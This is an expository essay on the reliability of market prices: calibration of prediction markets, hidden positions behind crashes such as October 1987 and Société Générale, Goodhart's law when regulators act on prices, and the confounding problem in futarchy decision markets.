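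If this result holds, prices in those liquid markets were inefficient relative to anyone with access to that system, even though the system alone did worse than the price. The main risk is that a web search on a settled question can return pages written after the outcome, and even a few would increase the weight the AI seems to deserve. Both tests used models from 2025. Newer models may do better against prices, but traders can use them too, and their trades would move prices towards the forecasts.

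### How much an ordinary observer should correct a price

Le's figures for Kalshi give a rough idea of what a price of 70 cents has meant. These percentages apply the formula above and leave out the general correction for YES contracts:

| Subject | 3 to 6 hours before closing | 2 days to a week | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 71% | 72% | 76% |
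| Finance | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 71% | 69% |

About half the variation behind these figures is noise, so it is safer to move only halfway from the price to the figure in the table. For a political contract a week before closing, an observer would then read 70 cents as about 76%. In sport, cryptocurrency and finance, an observer can use prices from the last week without correction, as long as enough people are trading to keep the spread small. Weather prices on the last day need a small correction towards 50%, and most prices more than a month before closing need a small correction away from it.

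For a contract at 5 cents, Kalshi's record suggests a probability nearer 3%, while Polymarket's suggests almost no correction on average. Either estimate is good enough for deciding how seriously to take an unlikely event, but not for deciding whether to buy the contract. With a share, the observer has no record of outcomes to correct the price with. They can assume they don't know whether today's price is too high or too low, but that doesn't mean the price is close to what the share is worth.

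## Do hidden positions change how real markets behave?

Wentworth's claim that hidden holdings affect how a market responds has so far rested on small invented markets, which cannot show how much the effect matters in practice. Testing that requires a case where many traders had positions or plans that others could not see, and someone later reconstructed them. The US stock market crash of October 1987 is the best-known case, because a presidential commission collected the trading records afterwards.

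### How portfolio insurance works

The plans at issue in 1987 were for portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits an investor's losses by selling as prices fall and buying as they rise. It imitates a put option without anyone buying one. *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987) gives an example in which a share starts at 10 dollars and rises or falls by 10% in each of two periods. Cash earns no interest. An investor with 1,000 dollars wants to end with at least 900.

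One way to do this would be to buy about 97 shares for 972 dollars and spend the other 28 on a put option that tops the portfolio up to 900 dollars if the shares do badly. The investor can get the same result by trading:

- At the start, buy 68.97 shares for about 690 dollars and keep 310 in cash.
- If the price falls to 9 dollars, sell half the shares. The investor then has 34.48 shares and 621 dollars in cash. If the price falls again, to 8.10, the total is exactly 900 dollars.
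- If the price rises to 11 dollars instead, spend all the cash on shares, which brings the holding to 97.18.

While the price is 10 dollars, an investor with this plan looks the same as one who intends to keep 68.97 shares whatever happens. After a 10% fall, the investor with the plan sells half the holding and the other sells nothing.

Most portfolio insurers in 1987 traded index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Selling futures offsets the risk of the shares the client keeps. It also affects share prices, because when futures become cheap relative to the shares in the index, other traders buy the futures and sell the shares to profit from the difference.

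### Grossman's warning

Grossman's paper circulated in August 1987, two months before the crash. He objected to the idea that a put option is redundant if investors can imitate it by trading. A traded put has a price, which goes up when many people want protection against a fall. If they all imitate the put instead, no price shows how many of them plan to sell.

His model has three dates. At the first, some investors adopt portfolio insurance. At the same time, other traders, who profit from temporary price swings, decide how much capital to keep ready rather than tie up elsewhere. At the second date, news arrives and the investors using portfolio insurance trade, which moves the price further than the news justifies unless the other traders have enough capital ready to take the opposite side. At the third date, the price returns to the level the news justifies.

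If the traders know how many investors have insurance, they can keep the right amount of capital ready. They could learn this from a put price, because it depends on how volatile people expect the share price to be. Without one, they have to guess. Grossman imagines that half the time nobody uses insurance and half the time most investors do. The traders then keep an average amount of capital ready, which sits idle when nobody is insured and runs out when most investors are. The insured investors don't know what their protection will cost either, since that depends on how many others will be selling at the same time.

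Grossman also described how traders might learn the amount of insurance. If that amount changes slowly, they can watch how much prices swing and commit more capital when the swings grow. He did not predict a crash. He called the existing effects on prices minuscule compared with what would happen if half of all pension fund managers adopted such strategies. Someone could therefore have understood in August which fact was hidden without knowing that there was enough insurance to be dangerous.

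### The crash

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, reported that the Dow Jones index fell 31% between the close on Tuesday 13 October and that on Monday 19 October. US shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3% of them changed hands. The index fell 22.6% on the Monday alone.

The fall began on Wednesday, when the US reported an August trade deficit about 1.5 billion dollars larger than expected and members of a congressional committee proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Investors had between 60 and 90 billion dollars of shares under portfolio insurance, an amount that had more than quadrupled during the year. Users of a typical insurance model were supposed to sell over 20% of their shares after a 10% fall. By Friday evening the market had fallen about 10%. Even on the lower estimate, the insurers should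 have sold at least 12 billion dollars of shares by then, but they had sold less than 4 billion. One client had followed all its adviser's instructions that week, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

The Task Force describes a group of aggressive trading firms that knew the insurers and a few mutual funds would have to sell, could see them falling behind, and had an opportunity to sell first and buy back at a lower price. On Monday morning, sell orders were so large that many dealers responsible for individual shares did not open trading in them for the first hour. Three insurers sold just under 2 billion dollars of shares that day, and three sold futures equivalent to another 2.8 billion.

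### Whether the insurers sold enough to matter

Many economists thought these amounts were far too small to cause such a fall. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that the insurers' sales on 19 October came to 0.2% of the value of the US stock market, and asked how that could lower prices by 20%. Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz used a model of competitive markets to calculate that the sales would have caused about a hundredth of the fall. Some economists looked instead for bad news about the economy, but had trouble finding any bad enough to explain the fall.

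*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) argues that the sceptics used the wrong standard to judge how much the sales lowered prices. Studies of individual companies usually find that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by at most 1%. Over four days, the insurers sold 13.75 billion dollars of stock, or 0.63% of the market, so by the same rule they lowered prices by at most 0.63%. But investors make separate decisions to trade in large amounts about 225 times as often in the whole market as in a typical less liquid share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of the daily volume in that share every day for 225 days.

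Their formula for the fall in price is

1 − e^(−x), where x = 0.0005 × (V ÷ 40)^(1/3) × (σ ÷ 2)^(4/3) × S.

V is the normal daily trading in millions of 2005 dollars, σ is the typical daily price movement in per cent, and S is the amount sold as a percentage of normal daily trading. For a share with 40 million dollars of daily trading and 2% daily movements, selling 1% of a day's volume lowers the price by 0.05%. In October 1987, V was about 31,700, σ was 1.35 and S was 67, which gives a fall of about 17%. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare this with the actual fall, and do the same for four other episodes:

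| Episode | Sales as a share of normal daily trading | Actual fall | Fall predicted by the formula | Fall if selling 1% of the market lowers prices 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | 265% | 25% | 46% | 1.4% |
| October 1987 | 67% | 32% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Futures sales on 22 October 1987 | 2.3% | 22% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Société Générale, January 2008 | 28% | 9% | 11% | 0.4% |
| "Flash crash" of May 2010 | 1.5% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

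The formula does much better than the conventional estimate, though it is close only for Société Générale. It predicts about half of the 1987 fall and an eighth of the 2010 fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that fast selling has a larger temporary effect and that the breakdown of normal trading made the 1987 fall worse. They estimated the 0.0005 figure from about 400,000 orders in individual US shares between 2001 and 2005, so applying it to the whole market in 1987 or 1929 is a long extrapolation.

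Kyle and Obizhaeva also chose episodes in which prices had crashed and data on the selling later became public. A fairer test would cover all large sales, including those not followed by a crash. In a 2019 draft of the paper, they estimated that sales as large as those of 22 October 1987 and May 2010 should occur several times a year. They conjectured that most do not cause a crash because the sellers sell more slowly.

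Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, who did not study crashes, estimated in 2021 that investing an extra dollar in the stock market raises its total value by about 5 dollars, because many institutions keep a fairly fixed share of their money in stocks and do not sell much when prices rise. Standard models imply a far smaller effect. The estimate depends on finding purchases unrelated to news about companies, since that news could itself raise prices, and critics can reasonably doubt that any statistical method removes all of it. Even if the estimate is right, multiplying the insurers' 0.63% by 5 gives a fall of only about 3%, which is too small to explain October 1987.

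### What other traders made of the selling

The effect of a sale depends on what potential buyers think it means. Suppose that bad news alone would lower prices by 5%, and that each fall of 1% leads insurers to sell enough to lower prices by a further k%. The total fall is then

5% ÷ (1 − k).

Prices fall by about 6% if k is 0.2, by 10% if it is 0.5, and by 25% if it is 0.8. As k approaches 1, the selling no longer stops at any price.

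The size of k depends on the amount of insurance and on how willing others are to buy when prices drop. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) concentrates on the willingness to buy. In traditional models, investors treat a fall in price as a bargain. In Gennotte and Leland's model, they also use the price to judge what shares are worth. If they don't know that insurers are selling for mechanical reasons, they may take the fall as a sign that someone has bad news, and hold back. This makes the market much less liquid, so prices can drop in a sudden jump even with relatively little hedging. This answers Leland and Rubinstein's question. The insured shares in 1987 amounted to about 3% or 4% of the value of the New York Stock Exchange, which may have been enough to cause such a drop if most potential buyers misunderstood the selling.

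Charles Jacklin, Allan Kleidon and Paul Pfleiderer proposed that a different misunderstanding led to the crash in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*. Portfolio insurers buy when prices rise, as they did for much of 1987. In their account, other investors underestimated how much of the buying was mechanical, so they took too much of it as evidence of good news. Suppose they saw 10 billion dollars of purchases and thought that insurers had made 2 billion of them. If insurers had really made 6 billion, only 4 billion could reflect good news instead of 8 billion, and share prices had risen too far. The crash corrected prices once investors learned how much insurance there was.

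These explanations differ on what an observer could have predicted. If k was large and nobody knew it, prices could have been right on average before the news. Good news would have set off mechanical buying and raised prices as much as bad news lowered them. Someone who knew the amount of insurance would have expected a large response without knowing its direction. On Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer's account, the same person would have known prices were too high.

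The Task Force's evidence gives their account some support. Pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly, and by August 1987 share prices were hard to justify by past standards. But prices had also risen steeply in Tokyo and London, and in October Japanese shares cost 70 times their annual earnings. Misread purchases by American portfolio insurers are unlikely to be the main reason for a rise in so many countries.

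### Investors with no formal plan

Robert Shiller doubted that portfolio insurance deserved so much attention. He surveyed investors right after the crash and reported the results in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors* (Shiller, 1988). Of the institutions that replied, 5.5% said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling to stop a loss, as did 10.1% of wealthy individuals. Shiller thought portfolio insurance was largely a more precise version of something investors already did, and that many of its users would have sold anyway. Advertising it might also have helped other traders anticipate and offset the selling.

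He put more weight on investors' state of mind. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said that in the days before 19 October they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929. When the market fell sharply the week before, many of them may have assumed that another crash had begun. The Task Force named the proposed tax law as a trigger, but only three of 284 institutions and none of 605 individuals mentioned it when they could add news stories they considered important.

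The survey has weaknesses as evidence against the insurance explanation. It counts institutions rather than money, so a few very large pension funds could account for much of the selling but little of the 5.5%. People who answered after the crash may also have exaggerated how much they had worried beforehand. And the tax proposal could have started the fall even if few investors had heard of it, as long as the specialists who held takeover shares sold them.

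Shiller's explanation, like Grossman's, depends on a hidden state, but a less clearly defined one. An intention to sell if prices fall by 10% affects the market in the same way whether it comes from a computer model or from a vague fear of another 1929. An official could have asked the insurance firms how much money they managed, but only a survey could have revealed the fear. Shiller thought evidence about investors' thinking might predict how volatile a market would be, but not the day of a crash.

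### Hidden positions in 2007 and 2008

In January 2008 Société Générale sold a very large position that almost nobody outside the bank knew about. One of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had bought 50 billion euros' worth of European index futures without permission, most of it in under three weeks, and hidden the purchases behind fictitious sales and forged documents. The bank told the French central bank and the market regulator, which let it delay a public announcement for three days while it sold. European shares fell by 9.4% between the close on Friday 18 January and their lowest point on Monday.

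An outside observer that Monday saw prices fall steeply during a banking crisis and had every reason to attribute the fall to the crisis. The US Federal Reserve held an unscheduled meeting that evening and announced an interest rate cut of 0.75 percentage points the next morning. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, later wrote that the Fed had not known about the rogue trades. Société Générale maintained that its sales had not seriously affected prices, because they never exceeded 8% of the trading on any one futures exchange. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula implies that sales of this size would lower prices by about 11%. Worries about the crisis surely caused some of the fall, so the close match between the formula and the actual fall is partly luck. But there is much less doubt than in 1987 that the position was hidden and about which way the bank had to trade.

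In August 2007, quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by computer, had a hidden overlap in their positions. Many had bought some of the same shares and sold short some of the same others. From 7 to 9 August many of them made exceptional losses, although the overall US market rose on the first two of those days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type, which lost heavily on all three days and recovered strongly on the 10th. They inferred that at least one large fund had closed its positions quickly, perhaps to meet a demand for cash, and that the resulting price changes had forced others to do the same.

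An observer who watched only the main share index would have missed almost all of the August 2007 episode. The quick recovery fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies, but forced selling remains an inference. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their comparison because no data are available on how much the funds sold.

### What an outsider could have predicted

At the start of October 1987, someone who knew how much portfolio insurance there was could have predicted that prices would overreact to news. Predicting a fall would have required either advance knowledge of the news or good reason to think prices were already too high. People in the market had discussed the danger of portfolio insurance turning a fall into a collapse, but most dismissed it because the sums seemed too small. An ordinary observer could therefore have known about the strategy without knowing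 whether a 5% shock would become a 6% fall or a 25% one.

By the evening of Friday 16 October, the direction was easier to predict. The insurers still had at least 8 billion dollars of sales to make, and about 14 billion if they were insuring 90 billion dollars of shares rather than 60. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula gives a further fall of 10% to 17% for sales of that size. Nobody had the formula then, but a trader who understood the insurers' rules could tell that they would have to sell.

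If enough traders had acted on knowledge of the insurers' backlog of sales, prices would have fallen on Friday instead of Monday. The trading firms that the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms studied sold $1.4 billion of shares on Friday but also bought $1.1 billion, so their net sales were tiny compared with what the insurers still had to sell. The Friday price may therefore have been inefficient relative to anyone who knew the backlog but efficient relative to an outsider who knew only the price and the news. This judgment covers one weekend and relies on figures that investigators compiled later. Buyers could have appeared on Monday, as they did after many other sharp falls.

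Hidden positions thus helped well-informed traders predict the direction of prices only for a short time, after the first fall had triggered a conditional plan and left its orders overdue. In January 2008, anyone who knew that Société Générale had to sell could be certain of the direction for a few days. The most useful thing anyone else could have known in advance was how strongly prices might react.

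### Data that reveal positions

Grossman had suggested past price movements as the clue, but they gave little warning in 1987. The typical daily movement was 1.35% in the month before the crash, compared with 1.11% over the previous year, and the Task Force did not consider volatility before October high by historical standards. Insurance that affects the market mainly after a large fall leaves few traces while prices are rising.

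Option prices could have shown more if the insurers had bought options. Puts on share indexes traded in 1987, but the insurers imitated them by trading futures, which added nothing to the demand for puts. Option prices today reflect what traders expect to happen in a crash. *Butterfly Implied Returns* (2023) uses them to estimate how far each large US share would fall in a crash, and combines the results into a measure of the crash's severity. An observer can use such an estimate to judge how bad a crash might be, but not when to expect it. The estimate also reflects only what option traders know or fear, so a position they have not heard of will not affect it.

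Open interest, the number of futures contracts that traders hold at the end of a day, would have been a poor guide to the insurers' future selling before 14 October. An insurer that had not yet begun to sell might have had no futures position at all. Reports of individual traders' positions have the same weakness, because they record what people hold rather than what they will do after a 10% fall. They became more useful once the insurers were selling. After the crash, the Task Force's staff obtained the daily positions of all large futures traders and matched them with share transactions. One of the Task Force's main recommendations was a system for monitoring trades across the related markets.

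The most direct remedy would have been to publish the plans. Some brokers for portfolio insurers already used "sunshine trading", announcing a large order some time before bringing it to the exchange so that buyers could gather. With totals from the firms that sold portfolio insurance and the rules they followed, anyone could have estimated how much they would sell after a fall of a given size. But individual insurers had a reason to keep quiet, because traders who knew of an order in advance could sell ahead of it as well as prepare to buy.

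Regulators now collect more information. Jiang's *Leveraged Speculators and Asset Prices* (2024) uses mandatory filings by US hedge funds to measure their borrowing, and presents evidence that heavy borrowing by speculators makes crashes in share prices more likely and more severe. A fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell when prices fall, as portfolio insurers do. Kyle said in the Smith School's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2014) that useful early warning systems are feasible. But his formula needs the size of the coming sale, and in January 2008 Société Générale's own managers did not learn of Kerviel's position until just before they had to sell it.

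A more recent episode shows how much can remain unknown even about a popular trade. Before August 2024, many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy assets elsewhere, a strategy called a carry trade. The Bank of Japan raised its interest rate on 31 July, and weak US employment figures followed two days later. On 5 August Japan's Nikkei share index fell by 12%, its largest one-day fall since October 1987, and the next day it recovered most of the loss. In a bulletin later that month, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, concluded that investors had amplified the fall by closing carry trades and other positions funded with borrowed money.

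Weekly US reports on futures positions had shown in early July that speculators were betting heavily against the yen. A reader could have predicted that a sudden rise in the yen would force many of them to buy it back, pushing it up further. But the reports cover only futures, and much of the yen borrowing takes place through private contracts between banks and investors. Even after the event, the Bank for International Settlements could only estimate the size of the trade at roughly 250 billion dollars.

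## Does a price stay informative once someone acts on it?

Kalshi's and Polymarket's records of accuracy come mostly from contracts on elections, games and the weather, and few people who could change those outcomes based their decisions on the price. But if a regulator rescues banks when their shares fall, traders will try to anticipate the rescue, and the banks' owners will have a reason to move the price.

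### Goodhart's law

The general worry goes back to British monetary policy. In the early 1970s, officials hoped to control the money supply using its past relation to interest rates and incomes, but that relation soon broke down. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, traces Goodhart's law to this remark. The law is that a measure tends to become unreliable once people act on it or aim at it.

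In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. The table follows the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and adds a price example for each.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure differs from the goal by some error, and picking a high measure tends to pick a high error | The most expensive of ten similar companies is probably overpriced |
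| Extremal | The usual relation fails at extreme values | Two pricing programs push an old biology text to $23.7 million |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | A candidate's supporters buy contracts on a win, which brings no votes |
| Adversarial | Other people distort the measure for their own ends | A bank's owners buy its shares to avoid an inspection |

### Choosing the option with the highest price

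Suppose an investor can fund one of several projects, and each has a market price. Let pᵢ be the price of project i and vᵢ what it will turn out to be worth. If

E[vᵢ | p₁, …, pₙ] = pᵢ

for every project, choosing the highest price is safe from the regressional variant. The choice depends only on the prices, and the condition holds whatever those prices are. The chosen project's expected value is therefore exactly its price, and no other project has a higher one.

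The result changes if each price is the project's value plus an independent error. Suppose ten projects have values with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The highest price will be about 122 on average, but that project will be worth only about 111, because the highest price usually includes a positive error. Decision theorists call this shortfall the optimizer's curse, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) links the regressional variant to it.

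If all the prices are equally noisy, the investor has still picked the best project on average. If some are noisier than others, the project with the highest price can be the wrong choice. A project priced at 120 with a typical error of 20 has an expected value of 104, while one priced at 115 with a typical error of 5 has an expected value of 112. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since an investor who knows how noisy each price is can use Bayes's rule to correct for the noise.

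Checking each price separately is not enough. Suppose two shops will earn the same unknown amount, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Traders in each shop's shares have seen a different survey of local demand, with a typical error of 10, so each price settles halfway between 100 and its survey's estimate. Each price is well calibrated by itself. But if the survey estimates are 120 and 100, the prices are 110 and 100, and someone who sees both should expect either shop to earn about 107. An investor who always buys the more expensive shop will overpay on average, which is why the condition above includes all the prices.

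Selection can do more harm when very large errors are more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when the gap between measure and goal has a long-tailed distribution, pushing the measure higher can become useless or harmful. For example, a reader who sorted Amazon's books by price to find the most valuable one would have found that biology text.

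The condition does not rule out the causal and adversarial variants, because it only describes how prices and values are related when nobody interferes with either. In colonial Hanoi, the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. A tail was good evidence of a dead rat until rat catchers began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed.

### When the price already includes the response

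A price can become useless to a decision-maker even if every trader is honest and well informed. Suppose a regulator wants to add 20 dollars to the value of a bank's share whenever the share would be worth less than 50 dollars without help. Traders know what each share is worth without help and expect the regulator to act. A share worth 40 dollars without help will be worth 60 after the rescue, and a share already worth 60 will get no help, so both trade at 60.

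An investor can use the price of 60 as an estimate, because both shares will be worth that much. The regulator, who needs to know what the bank would be worth without help, cannot tell from the price whether to act. The same is true of every price from 50 up to 70.

A fixed response to a price of 60 does not help either. If the regulator always rescues banks at that price, the stronger one will be worth 80. If it never does, the weaker one will be worth 40. If it tosses a coin, the weaker one will be worth 50 on average and the stronger one 70. None of these responses is consistent with both shares trading at 60. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, prove that the market has no equilibrium when the regulator has no information except the price. They interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks because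 doing so would lose them money.

The regulator can solve the problem by inspecting the bank accurately enough. The two possible banks behind any ambiguous price differ by 20 dollars. If an inspection is never wrong by more than 8 dollars and puts the bank at 47, the bank must be worth between 39 and 55, so a price of 60 shows that it is worth 40 rather than 60. If the error could be as large as 12 dollars, an inspection result of 50 would fit both banks. In general, Bond and colleagues find that the largest possible error must be less than half the value of the rescue, which here means less than 10 dollars.

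Even an inspection just inside this limit can lead to more than one result. If traders expect the regulator to rescue some banks slightly above 50, they will pay more for those banks. Their prices then match those of banks only slightly below 50, and the regulator finds it hard to tell the two groups apart by inspection. It therefore rescues some of the stronger banks, as traders expected. In the model, a regulator that watches share prices may intervene too often for this reason, while one that watches the price of bank debt may intervene too seldom.

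The difficulty arises because the rescue raises the share price. If the regulator instead closed weak banks at a cost of 20 dollars to shareholders, a bank worth 40 would trade at 20 and one worth 60 would trade at 60. Each price would then correspond to only one bank value, so the regulator could act on the price without an inspection.

There is some evidence that prices behave this way outside the model. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Robert DeYoung and co-authors, which found that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price when examiners gave the banks an unexpectedly poor rating. That makes sense if investors expected the rating to lead to corrective action. Other studies that Bond and colleagues cite found that the price of a bank's debt was only weakly related to the bank's risk when government support was more likely.

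### Steering by inflation forecasts

Central banks face the same problem when they use market prices to forecast inflation. Suppose a central bank aims for 2% inflation, and inflation is on course to reach 5% unless the bank raises interest rates. If traders expect it to do so, contracts on inflation will imply 2%, and the bank will see no reason to act. If traders expect it to do nothing, the contracts will imply 5%, the bank will raise rates, and the traders will be wrong.

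In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) considered a central bank that targets private forecasts, including those implicit in asset prices. They showed that strict targeting is typically inconsistent with any rational expectations equilibrium. Looser rules based on forecasts are prone to having several equilibria. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately has to rely on its own explicit model of the economy, much as the bank regulator has to rely on inspections.

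*Indeterminacy from Inflation Forecast Targeting*, an article in the Richmond Fed's *Economic Quarterly*, argues that having several equilibria is not a real danger to policymakers, because there is only one that people could learn to expect from experience. This argument does not help with strict targeting, where no equilibrium exists.

Acting on prices can also discourage people from gathering information. A speculator who discovers that a bank is in trouble would normally sell its shares short and profit when they fell. If the fall leads the regulator to rescue the bank, the shares recover and the speculator may lose money. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) models this effect and shows that it can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know, which leaves less information in the price.

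### Ways around the feedback problem

Bond and colleagues consider several remedies besides better inspections. Watching the prices of both shares and debt removes the extra equilibria, because those with too much intervention are consistent only with the share prices and those with too little only with the debt prices. Publishing the regulator's findings before trading starts also removes them, though banks may then be less willing to let inspectors in. Neither remedy works if the regulator's information is poor.

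An event contract that pays 1 dollar if the regulator intervenes lets the regulator tell the two banks apart, however poor that information is, by looking at the contract price alongside the share price. Both banks' shares would trade at 60 dollars, but the contract on the weaker bank's rescue would trade at 1 dollar and the contract on the stronger bank's at zero. This requires an intervention that outsiders can verify, which rules out a private conversation with the bank's managers.

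The regulator might also commit in advance to a rule based only on the price. For example, it could rescue every bank priced below 59 dollars and none above 61, with the chance of rescue falling steadily from 100% to 0% between those prices. A bank worth 40 dollars unaided would then trade at about 59.10 and have a 95% chance of rescue, and a bank worth 60 would trade at about 60.90 and have a 5% chance. But banks worth slightly more or less than 50 would all be rescued about half the time. According to Bond and colleagues, any such rule must depart from what the regulator wants over a range of bank values at least as wide as the size of the rescue.

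This rule also requires very accurate prices. Banks worth anywhere from 39 to 61 dollars without aid would all trade within 2 dollars of one another, so if a price were off by 50 cents, the regulator's estimate of the bank's value without aid would be off by about 5.50 dollars.

### Markets that choose between actions

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using markets to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy when applied to government. For example, a company's board could open two markets in contracts that pay 1 dollar if the company survives for five years. The first market would refund buyers if the board kept the chief executive, and the second would refund them if the board dismissed the chief executive. The board would then dismiss the chief executive if the price was higher in the first market, and keep the chief executive if it was higher in the second.

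These prices can make the wrong action look better, because a conditional price reflects why someone would take an action as well as what the action would do. Suppose the company is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, and the board knows which but traders don't.

| | Company is sound | Company is in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the board dismisses the chief executive | 10% | 70% |
| Chance of survival if the chief executive stays | 80% | 30% |
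| Chance of survival after a dismissal | 90% | 40% |

Dismissal raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in both cases. But a dismissal also suggests that the company is in trouble, so a contract conditional on it is worth

(0.1 × 90 + 0.7 × 40) ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 46 cents,

while a contract conditional on keeping the chief executive is worth

(0.9 × 80 + 0.3 × 30) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 67.5 cents.

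Both prices are the right estimates for someone who learns what the board did. They are the wrong guide for deciding what to do.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015. Ten years later, the blogger Dynomight revived it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* and argued that putting the market in charge of the decision does not remove the problem. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The exchange will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pay holders of that contract $1 if the coin lands heads, and refund everyone who bought contracts on the other coin.

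If traders will learn before the market closes whether coin B is the heads coin or the tails coin, its contract is worth nearly a dollar today. Buyers win if B is the heads coin and get their money back if it is the tails coin, because the market will then choose A. Coin A's contract is worth only 60 cents, although A is the better coin. Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that Bolton Bailey set up a real market on these rules and that traders priced B far above A.

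Dynomight acknowledged that the final prices in that market were sound, since everyone knew the truth about B by then, but described a second version in which prices can still be misleading when the market closes. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market ends at once, and an equal chance that traders learn what coin B is. The market is therefore as likely to end before the news as after it, and a price x for coin B breaks even when

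½ × (0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − x) = 0,

which gives about 74 cents. If the market ends before the news, the exchange flips coin B, the worse choice.

Hanson accepts that both markets give biased prices, but he calls the flaw minor because it arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before somebody makes the decision. He would let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market, and announce the time of a decision just before making it. If the right time is uncertain, traders could choose each day between coin A, coin B and waiting. No news could then arrive between the trading and the choice, and coin B would cost 59 cents.

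One reader of Dynomight's post defended futarchy differently, arguing that the market might still choose the best action even if the prices for other actions were misleading. On this view, contracts on an unlikely action may be too expensive, because buyers expect a refund unless good news arrives, but anyone who saw a bad action about to win would sell. The second coin market shows that this defence can fail when news might arrive before the decision.

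Hanson's remedies require the decision-maker's cooperation, so they could work for a board that designs its own market and sticks to the timetable. They don't help an outsider who looks up a market's estimate of the chance of war if a president gives an order, because the order itself would reveal something about the president's intentions. Dynomight recommends treating such prices like statistics from an observational study, which can show that two things go together without showing that one causes the other.

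### Choosing at random

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions by chance. If the board tossed a coin to decide the chief executive's future, traders would learn nothing about the company from a dismissal. The two contracts would be worth 65 and 55 cents, and the difference would be the 10 points that dismissal actually adds. The board could use its own judgement 99% of the time, toss a coin the other 1%, and let the contracts count only when the coin decides.

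Randomising also removes a reason for traders to lie. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can gain by getting a worse action chosen. Suppose a sponsor always takes the action with the higher forecast and pays traders $1,000 times their reduction in that forecast's expected squared error. The market forecasts a 78% chance of success for action A and 40% for action B, but one trader knows the true chances are 80% and 70%.

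If the trader corrects both forecasts, the sponsor takes A and the trader earns 40 cents. If the trader instead corrects B and falsely lowers A to 69%, the sponsor takes B, so nobody ever tests the false forecast for A, and the trader earns 90 dollars.

In 2011, Yiling Chen and co-authors proved the conditions under which such a market gives traders a strict incentive to be honest. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates their result: the sponsor must choose an action at random and give every action some chance of being chosen. The sponsor must also divide each reward by the probability of choosing the action it belongs to. An honest trader in the example then earns 90.40 dollars on average, and the lie about A would cost the trader 12.10 dollars.

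To keep traders honest, the sponsor must sometimes take an action that looks worse. Doing this less often means fewer bad decisions but larger payments when it happens. If the sponsor takes B only 1% of the time, it owes the trader about 9,000 dollars on average whenever it does. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) therefore suggests asking traders to forecast a proxy for the outcome, so that the sponsor can always take the action that looks best. That brings back the risk that the proxy will diverge from the goal.

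*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers cryptocurrency projects that use conditional prices of their own tokens to approve proposals. It describes ways a proposer could raise the price conditional on approval without creating matching value for token holders, and concludes that such a system still needs human reviewers.

### Do manipulators succeed?

People who try to push a price away from the truth give other traders a chance to profit. In a 2009 model by Hanson and Ryan Oprea, a manipulator wants the price near a target that other traders are unsure of. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate on average, because being informed becomes more profitable and so more traders do research. Noise attracts informed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model for the same reason. The argument holds only if traders have enough money to correct the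 price and a way to learn the truth.

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. Traders held clues like those in Plott and Sunder's experiments, and in some sessions half of them also earned a bonus for a higher price. These manipulators made higher offers, but the other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were about as accurate as without the bonus. In 2013 Cary Deck and colleagues gave manipulators much more money and stronger incentives, and those manipulators destroyed the information in prices and misled people who used them to make forecasts.

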